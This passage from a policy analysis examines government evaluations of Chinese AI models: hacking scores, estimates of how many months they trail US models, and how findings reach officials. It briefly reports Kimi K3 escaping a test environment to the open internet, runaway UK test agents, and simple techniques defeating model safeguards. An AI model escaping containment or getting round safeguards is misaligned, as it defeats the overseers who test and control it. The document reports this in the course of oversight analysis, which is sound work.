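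GLM-5.2's score of 24% is higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's own report, published six days earlier. The two teams may have set up the test differently. Whatever the reason, a difference of two or three points between reports should not count as evidence that one model is better than another. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 within the same assessment is more convincing.

Both institutes described Kimi K3 as "significantly below" the leading models, and these figures support that. But only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its Chinese developer was about to let anyone download it. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but it does prove that the model can complete the attack, at least on a network with no defenders.

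Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less reliable than the other models' because UK AISI and CAISI derived it from ExploitBench alone, whereas the other scores draw on several kinds of hacking task. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers, its score will be misleading, and its wider error bars do not fully account for this.

The American models again had their system-level safeguards off, so the results don't show how much help a typical criminal could get from each model. A criminal using an American model would face its filters, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. The practical gap between the American models and Kimi K3 could therefore be smaller than the measured gap in ability. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot later published the model's weights under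 a custom licence, so users can now run it on their own machines.

The assessment also did not establish how the model behaves when nobody tells it to attack. Khanna cites a researcher's report that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. UK AISI's accident with American agents in July suggests that this problem is not limited to Chinese models.

### The September report on GLM-5.3

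Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

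Anthropic thought the gap was smaller in one important skill, producing working attacks. In its tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reported that simple techniques got round the Chinese model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers consider Chinese models dangerous. It gains less from admitting that a free rival nearly matches its restricted model, so the 12% figure is more credible than the claim about safeguards.

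Japan has since become the third government to test GLM-5.3. Its AI safety institute published an evaluation on 30 October, which found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited CAISI's finding and added that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing would be enough to remove the model's safeguards.

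### How long the reports took

The next table measures each delay from the model's release, or from its announcement in the case of GLM-5.3.

| Model | Released | Report published | Delay | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months | Capability, cost, security, safeguards, censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 days | Same report |
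| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 6 weeks | Same report |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Capability, censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 days | Capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | Capability, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Hacking, safeguards |
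| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days | Hacking |

CAISI works much faster than it did on its first report, but it has not continued to speed up. The two reports that took a week were narrow, and CAISI described the one on Kimi K3 as preliminary. The detailed study of GLM-5.2 took a month.

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later, so almost a third of the month-long delay came after the work was done. Officials with access to the draft may have known the results earlier, but businesses, local governments and most foreign governments had to wait for publication.

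CAISI's warning about DeepSeek came too late for many developers. By the time it reported that R1's successors were easy to hijack, downloads of DeepSeek models had already grown about elevenfold. Developers who had built products on the models faced the expense of switching. A warning in February would have reached many of them before they chose a model. The report could still influence later buyers, but the market shock that had made R1 important was long over.

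Speed matters when testing a model's hacking ability, because nobody can recall published weights. The Kimi K3 report came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. That was too little time to repair many networks, but enough to alert the people who watch them for intruders. The report also gives ministers an answer when journalists ask whether the new model is as dangerous as Mythos. A fuller report in late August would probably have been more accurate but less useful for both purposes.

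*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. CAISI has not yet been that fast. With a staff of about 30, it could probably meet the target only by running a few automated tests first and adding the slower work on security and safeguards later. This staged approach would suit the evidence so far, provided that officials understood the first report as provisional. If the first report underestimated a model and ministers stopped paying attention before the correction arrived, it would do more harm than a delay.

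### Measurement or promotion

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and its duties include supporting American leadership in AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the DeepSeek report for that purpose. In NIST's announcement, he said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He also called the report an evaluation of "adversary AI", a phrase that the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* repeated near the top. When V4 Pro appeared to trail by eight months, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

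An agency trying to sell American models would want Chinese ones to look weak and unsafe, and the September 2025 report described DeepSeek's models as both. It also generalised about cost from a single American model and listed adoption among DeepSeek's failings while its downloads were booming. Describing Kimi K2 Thinking's gains as "modest" also tended to make a Chinese model look weak.

The choice of what to publish may matter more than the wording of the reports. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, yet reports on Chinese models came out in July and September. If CAISI's tests of unreleased American models stay private while its tests of Chinese models become public, readers will see far more of the Chinese models' weaknesses. An innocent explanation is that American companies might stop supplying unreleased models if CAISI published every flaw,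 but the effect on the public record is the same whatever the reason.

But several findings are hard to explain as promotion. In May 2026 CAISI reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American competitor, reversing its September 2025 finding, which had helped American sellers. It also reported that no public attack had hijacked GLM-5.2, and it used Z.ai's own prompt to raise the model's mathematics scores. It published figures showing where Chinese models had beaten American ones.

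CAISI also stopped publishing findings on censorship, which were the easiest way to embarrass a Chinese developer. Khanna, a Democratic critic of the administration, complained that this left a "critical gap" in the government's knowledge. The omission is evidence against the theory that the reports exist to discredit Chinese products, but it also means CAISI was no longer publishing the one kind of result specifically requested in the Action Plan passage.

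UK AISI's work is the best outside check on CAISI's findings. It endorsed the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models, and its separate tests of GLM-5.2 produced the same closest match as CAISI's on short hacking tasks. UK AISI is not entirely disinterested, because Britain depends on American goodwill for access to new models, but it also published the large price advantage that CAISI's method could not detect. DeepSeek's own figures, like CAISI's, show V4 Pro behind US models on some tests. On a hard test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek reported 37.7% for V4 Pro and 44.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to International Business Times Australia.

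The safeguards comparisons are harder to interpret than the rest because they mix the effect of a developer's nationality with the effect of releasing a model's weights. In the GLM-5.2 report, the American models that CAISI ran with their filters on, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were all closed. An American open-weight model would also lack those filters once someone had downloaded it. A buyer choosing between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 needs to know that their safeguards differ, but the difference is only partly evidence that Chinese developers are careless. CAISI could separate the two effects by including an American open-weight model in every safeguards test, as it did with gpt-oss in its first report.

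The measurements are therefore more trustworthy than the announcements about them. The bias in the announcements could also harm the government that issued them. A minister who heard in July that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the best American models might feel reassured, but the more urgent news for his own networks was that a model about to become freely available had completed the whole simulated attack.

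## Measuring how many months one country's models trail another's

The main finding of CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro was that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. This is a capability lag, the time between one country's models reaching a level of ability and another's reaching it. Officials who know nothing about benchmarks can use such a figure, because it suggests how long they have before a rival country, or anyone who downloads its models, can do what the best American models do today. But nobody can observe a lag directly, and CAISI's estimate depends on its choices of tests, weights and dates.

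### From test answers to a score

CAISI estimates V4 Pro's ability with an approach based on item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. A model that solves half of a hard set of tasks therefore scores higher than one that solves half of an easy set. A simple average would be a poor measure because CAISI has not given every model every test, so the average would depend on how hard each model's tests were.

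CAISI's version assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the logistic function, which gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises towards 100% as ability increases. CAISI fitted it to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, finding the abilities and difficulties that best matched the successes and failures. It weighted five domains equally (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks.

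CAISI then converted the abilities into points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a lead of D points:

Odds multiplier = 10^(D/400)

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^1.15, or about 14. If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds would be about 14 to one, so it would solve the task about 93% of the time.

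| Model | Points, with 95% margin of error | Odds compared with V4 Pro | Success on a task V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.7 times | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | – | 50% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14 times | 93% |

On a harder task that V4 Pro would solve only 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a 400-point increase as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, rather than in the odds. A tenfold jump in probability is impossible for any task that the weaker model already solves more than 10% of the time.

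V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not score 50% and 93% on any of CAISI's benchmarks, because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. On the abstract puzzles, for example, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Suppose both models always solve three tasks out of ten, neither ever solves another three, and V4 Pro solves the remaining four half the time. V4 Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 67%, even with the full 460-point lead on those four tasks.

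### From a score to a date

To turn points into months, CAISI plots models by release date and fits a straight line to each country's frontier models. Its July report on GLM-5.2 defines these as models that scored higher than any earlier model from the same country, and starts the line at OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to support step-by-step reasoning (CAISI fits the Chinese line in the same way). An analyst can then find the date at which the American line reached a Chinese model's score:

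Lag = Chinese model's release date − date at which the US line reached the same score

V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, most closely matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI also found that American models were roughly eight months ahead of Chinese models overall.

If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier gained 460 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month of progress, so luck on individual tasks probably makes little difference to the estimated lag.

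Individual American models can be far from the line, however. On a line drawn from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6's score of 999 belongs in late November 2025, but Anthropic released the model in February. By this measure, one of America's best models was more than two months behind the American frontier. A Chinese lag of a month or two would therefore be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between leading companies, but a lag of eight months is large enough to distinguish.

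The May comparison included only models that the public could use, which left out Mythos Preview. Officials therefore could not learn from the comparison how far China was behind the best models that American companies had built but not released.

### What officials learned from the estimate

DeepSeek's published scores put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI estimated that it trailed by most of a year. An official who relied on DeepSeek's scores would have thought that America's lead was almost gone.

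But the two-month figure was CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek's own technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, said that V4 Pro trailed the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". *DeepSeek V4*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, said the gap felt larger than that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* described DeepSeek's range as broadly consistent with estimates that America led by about seven months.

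An official who had read all this would have revised a guess of six or seven months to eight, a small gain over the next best source. An official who had seen only DeepSeek's charts would have learned much more from CAISI. CAISI also showed where V4 Pro was behind, which a single number from DeepSeek could not show.

CAISI's private benchmarks may have lengthened the lag, since developers are less able to train on the answers or adjust their training until scores rise. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure the effect with 17 benchmarks. It set score thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. Open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones.

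The first of these ranges is close to DeepSeek's estimate and the second to CAISI's, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the type of test. Some of the extra lag on private benchmarks may not be real, though. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the developer, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself. The analysis also notes that OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could make closed models look further ahead.

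CAISI describes CTF-Archive, the hacking benchmark on which V4 Pro did poorly, as public, so secret questions cannot explain the result. DeepSeek had not reported a score on the benchmark. A government can correct for such omissions without secret questions by running the same set of tests on every model.

### How much CAISI's choices matter

CAISI tested V4 Pro on only one hacking benchmark and one abstract reasoning benchmark, so each counted for a fifth of its result, while each of the three mathematics tests counted for a fifteenth. PortBench, the private test of rewriting programs, counted for a tenth. V4 Pro was furthest behind on the hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench tests, which were a third of the tests but had half the weight. A plain average of the nine scores puts V4 Pro about five percentage points behind Opus 4.6, while CAISI's weights put it nearly eight points behind.

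CAISI's weights are reasonable for a government. Without them, three mathematics tests on which all the leading models score above 90% would count three times as much as hacking. But a company would find no lag behind Opus 4.6 if it wanted a model for mathematics, and a long lag if it wanted one for security work.

The tests also change between reports. The July report on GLM-5.2 lists no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly, and adds ExploitBench to the hacking tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Chinese models may have narrowed their lag behind American ones by two months since April, but some of the apparent gain could have come from leaving out abstract reasoning.

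Item response theory involves a choice of model. *Machine Psychometrics (2026)* describes a two-parameter form, which gives each task a second number, its discrimination, that reflects how well the task separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI's one-parameter form assumes that all tasks do this equally well, so a badly worded question can count as much as a good one. It also treats ability as a single quantity. If two models attempt the same tasks with the same weights, their scores depend only on how many tasks they solve, not on which ones.

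That assumption fits V4 Pro poorly, because it matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics but was well behind it in hacking. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that when a model fails easy questions but passes much harder ones, its pattern of results is surprising even if its final score is ordinary. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter form because it is simple and predicts results well. In July it also fitted a separate statistical model for hacking, which partly addresses the objection.

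CAISI staff helped write federal guidance on analysing evaluation results in February 2026. According to a summary by Future Ethics, a research lab, evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions and, in some cases, report results from several models. CAISI published its formula but reported the lag from only one statistical model. Repeating the calculation with the two-parameter form would show whether the eight-month estimate depended on the choice of statistical model.

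V4 Pro's hacking score is another weakness, because CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks. Item response theory can fill such gaps by calculating an expected score from a model's ability and the difficulty of the tasks it did not attempt. But that score depends partly on the method's assumptions. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that gaps in tables of AI results are often by design, and that analysts must account for why they exist. CAISI did not say how many tasks V4 Pro attempted. In July it gave margins of error for the other models' scores on this test but none for V4 Pro's.

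CAISI also published no score for GPT-5.4 mini on the abstract puzzles, because technical problems affected the run. The missing score matters for the cost comparison, in which GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model. CAISI supported the choice by noting that GPT-5.4 mini's 749 points were close to V4 Pro's 800, but the two models may have earned their points on different subjects.

Test settings can change a score by more than the difference between two models. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, while CAISI measured 74%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, tools and token budgets. Comparing DeepSeek's 80.6% with CAISI's 79% for Opus 4.6 would put the Chinese model ahead, but it was five points behind when CAISI tested both under its own settings.

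CAISI uses the same tools and budgets for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, though a fixed budget still penalises a model that needs more tokens to do the same work. On the abstract puzzles, a commenter on the LessWrong analysis gives official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's scores for both models were about six points lower, partly because it averages the results differently. The gap between the two models therefore hardly changed.

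CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, but the set could still have been unfair, because anyone who knew where Chinese models were usually weak could have chosen those subjects. More openness would help. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases (2026)* argues that evaluators should publish results for each question, so that others can look for faulty questions and signs that models had seen the answers. CAISI could number PortBench's tasks and publish each model's result on each one without revealing the tasks. Critics could then try other weights and see how much the eight-month gap changed.

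### Why other estimates differ

Most other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whereas CAISI compares China with the United States. For now this makes little difference, because the leading open models are mostly Chinese. Restricting the LessWrong analysis to Chinese open models gave basically the same results back to July 2024, with a few exceptions.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The counting method may explain part of the difference from CAISI's eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Treating Kimi K2.6 as "similar to GPT-5" gives a lag of more than eight months. Counting from the first closed model to score at least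 as high gives about five, unless another model reached that score before Gemini 3 Pro.

Epoch's margins of error are also wide. Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar estimate using the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind the first closed model that scored at least as high, whereas CAISI had matched GLM-5.2 with a model about six months older. yaroslavvb adds that this is the lag at GLM-5.2's own level, and that the best closed model was well ahead, scoring 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.

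UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months, from July 2026, covers only hacking. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and found V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in hacking even at release. UK AISI gives the network test less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks, but the result suggests that V4 Pro was further behind in long attacks than in single skills.

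The American and British figures for hacking do not suggest that CAISI routinely exaggerates America's lead. In September, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind American models in hacking. The following month, *Open-weight models*, from the private group Epoch AI, listed a longer estimate of six to seven months for the same model.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with public US models in five domains | About 8 months |
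| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models overall | About 6 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models in hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models on a general index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models in hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
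| Same analysis | Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed models on a general index | 3.4 months |

A model's lag in hacking may differ from its general lag because of how the developer trained it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers and Moonshot would have had few to copy. If so, a Chinese model's short general lag would be a poor guide to the danger it posed to computer networks.

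Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found only a small gap between the best American and Chinese models on a leaderboard. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites a Stanford report among those saying China appears to be erasing the American lead. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

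A percentage gap like this doesn't measure time, and on some scales it means very little. V4 Pro's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260, but CAISI could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any of its predictions, and the gap would shrink to 20%. Some leaderboards rank models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and people may barely notice a difference on everyday questions even if one model is much better at breaking into computers.

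It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart showed America pulling away, but The Decoder objected that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap. The LessWrong analysis found that the lag had grown since January 2025, but UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025. By late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was reporting a possible lag of up to nine months.

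A single check of the rankings can also mislead officials, because a model's position depends on when competitors release new models. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, after several American companies released new ones.

All these lags measure how long ago closed models reached the level that Chinese or open models have reached today. Officials preparing their defences also need to know when Chinese or open models will match today's best closed models. UK AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only three months after Mythos Preview, though less reliably, so officials who had counted on eight months to repair weak networks would have had only three.

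## Getting a finding to the people who decide

Knowing how far a rival's models lag, or that one of them can take over a company network, helps a government only if the information reaches someone with the authority to act on it in time. The earlier estimates of an institute's worth reduced this to one number, uptake, but a finding can get lost at several points between the laboratory and the decision.

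### From a test result to a decision

Someone has to choose who receives the finding. If it concerns hacking, it might go to the agency that defends government networks, the responsible minister and the model's developer. Leaving someone out is hard to correct, because people don't know to ask for a finding they have never heard of.

The finding also has to be in a form its reader can use. A network defender wants to know which weaknesses the model exploited, while a minister wants to know what to do this month. Shortening the finding for the minister loses information. Narayan's summary of the Mythos result, for example, left out that the test network had no defenders.

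Findings can reach government quickly. UK AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre about its runaway agents the day it detected them. By contrast, the public did not see CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 until nine days after it was ready.

Testers must also say how sure they are. In the invented example from earlier, the government should protect its networks if the chance of a real change in attackers' abilities is above 25%. If the institute writes only that a model "may" help attackers, one minister could take that to mean 10% and another 50%, and they would make opposite decisions. Testers have a fair reason to avoid percentages, since they measure what a model can do and not how likely anyone is to use it. But if they don't estimate the probability, someone who knows less will have to.

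Finally, officials who receive a finding should have to reply to it. The National Transportation Safety Board is a useful American precedent. It investigates crashes and, like CAISI, cannot regulate anyone. When the board sends the transportation secretary a safety recommendation, federal law requires the secretary to answer in writing within 90 days. The secretary can refuse the recommendation but has to give reasons. CAISI has no right to a reply, and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to it.

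Even if a finding has an 80% chance of getting through each of these five steps, it has only a 33% chance of getting through them all, assuming the chances are independent.

### Private briefing and publication

An institute can brief officials privately, publish its findings, or do both. A private briefing can include details that would help an attacker, and secret intelligence about who might use them. Testers can be blunter about a developer when its customers aren't reading, and can report rough results they would not yet defend in public.

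Few people hear a private warning, and outsiders cannot check it. A minister can also ignore it with little political risk, because Parliament and the press do not know it exists.

Publishing a finding reaches people whom officials would not think to invite to a briefing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that need better cyber defences. Their managers do not have security clearances, so officials can send them advice but not the secret evidence behind it. A bank with a tight budget may want to see that evidence before it pays for new software.

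Outside experts can also correct a published finding. But publishing is slower, because every sentence has to hold up under hostile reading, and it gives politicians something to quote, as CAISI's first DeepSeek report did for Lutnick.

An institute can brief officials at once and publish a less detailed version soon afterwards, which gets most of the benefits of both. This works only if the institute decides when the public version appears, or a rule set in advance fixes the timing. If the officials who were briefed can stop publication, they can bury any finding they would rather not act on.

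### The British and American routes

Jade Leung is UK AISI's chief technology officer, and when the New York Times visited in May 2026 she was also advising the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI. She could explain a result to him without any department rewriting it first. According to the newspaper's account in The Indian Express, she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond to it.

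The institute's links with the security agencies work similarly. Adam Beaumont, its interim director at the time, had come from GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre already advises companies and public bodies on their defences, so using a hacking result is part of its staff's job. Transformer also reports that UK AISI feeds its work into regulatory regimes and appears to have more influence across government than CAISI.

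These routes are short, but they depend heavily on individuals. A prime minister chooses his own advisers, and by November Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer. An adviser who also helps to run the institute has an interest in presenting its work as important, and a prime minister who hears about AI mainly from her may not hear from anyone who thinks the tests are misleading. Conversations also leave Parliament little to examine. The letter that UK AISI's directors wrote to Burnham in November is easier to examine, because it has a date, named authors and a recipient who can be asked what he did about it.

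The American design relied more on formal arrangements. NIST calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact". That role brings in information from companies, but it does not carry findings to the president. A finding ordinarily has to go through the head of NIST and the commerce secretary before it reaches the White House.

CAISI can also reach other agencies through the taskforce that gives feedback on its evaluations. The Commerce Department announced the taskforce, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), in November 2024, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. A specialist on nuclear weapons or disease can tell CAISI whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous, then take the result back to an agency with its own budget and powers. But the members are experts who still have to persuade their superiors.

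President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, required the institute to report its findings to the president at least once a year. It is unclear whether anyone still followed this requirement under President Trump, who rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

### How CAISI lost its public voice

The change began around April 2026, when Lutnick invited White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to help him manage CAISI, according to a senior Commerce Department official cited by CNA.

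The Wall Street Journal later reported that White House officials had ordered CAISI to take down the announcement of its May testing agreements while they finished an executive order on the same subject. The report, carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter.

Trump nearly signed that order in late May, and technology executives had already been invited to the Oval Office. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against it by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump cancelled the ceremony, then signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

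The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through NIST, on the design of the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce about a particular model, and the order does not mention CAISI.

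This route helps with findings about hacking because the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which can give civilian departments binding orders about their networks, no longer need a small office in the Commerce Department to persuade them that a result matters. But the classified process covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology would not become a covered model, and a warning about it would have to reach officials some other way.

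Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum. Trump addressed it to fifteen senior officials, not including the commerce secretary. It required the NSA and the director of national intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and to submit them to the science adviser and the national cyber director for review before any publication. It also directed the director of national intelligence to prioritise analysing foreign AI, which overlaps with CAISI's duty to assess Chinese models.

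The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the executive order into effect. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more say over evaluations, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

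OpenAI took CAISI's side. It spoke to officials about preserving the centre's power and publicly called for it to have more resources. OpenAI may sincerely think CAISI's testers are good, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer them, because CAISI cannot delay a release and security agencies might try to.

CBS News reported that the secret testing framework, which the administration finished by the beginning of August, did not require the government or the companies to publish the results of a review, or even to say that one had taken place. The public learned about one review only because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

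Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A separate letter from five Democratic senators, sent on 3 August, asked instead how the administration decided to restrict access to American models, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The senators complained of a "black-box" process, and the way CAISI's reports stopped was similarly opaque.

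If officials had meant the halt to last only until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August, but in November AP still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

### What came out after the halt

That description does not fit the whole period since June. CAISI published reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July, the first about five weeks after news of the halt, and on a third, GLM-5.3, in September.

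These reports include American models mostly for comparison. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test in the Kimi K3 report, which was more than twice Kimi K3's score. The report's headline finding was that the Chinese model was behind, but the result also shows that the best American models were very dangerous with their filters off.

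The halt may not have caused this pattern. The AI Action Plan had already called for evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI's best-known reports before June also covered such models. The most likely explanation is that officials stopped everything in June and soon made an exception for work the president had asked for, though none of them has said so publicly.

Choosing which reports to publish by their results misleads readers more than choosing by subject. If officials publish every report on a Chinese model and none on an American one, readers can infer nothing from the silence about American models, but they can still trust the reports they get. If officials select by result, even the published reports become misleading as a group. Suppose ten assessments, with invented results, put Chinese models 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 months behind, an average of six months. If officials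 released only the four that found a lag of seven months or more, the published average would be 7.75 months, even though every report was honest.

So far the record looks more like selection by subject than by result. The September report put GLM-5.3 just four months behind in hacking, so a White House that wanted only flattering results would have had good reason to hold it back. But with only three reports to go on, we could easily miss a fourth that officials suppressed.

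NIST has withheld findings before. Near the end of Biden's term, it completed a report on an exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. According to MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), the report was one of several NIST documents withheld because they might conflict with the new administration's policies. The exercise was separate from CAISI's evaluations, but the case shows that a change of president can be enough to stop a finished report from being published.

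### Under the White House's eye

In October the White House increased its control over AI policy. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, but none from the Commerce Department. It says the leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff.

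Eight days later, news emerged of the plan to move three senior CAISI officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, AP described informal reporting to a White House office.

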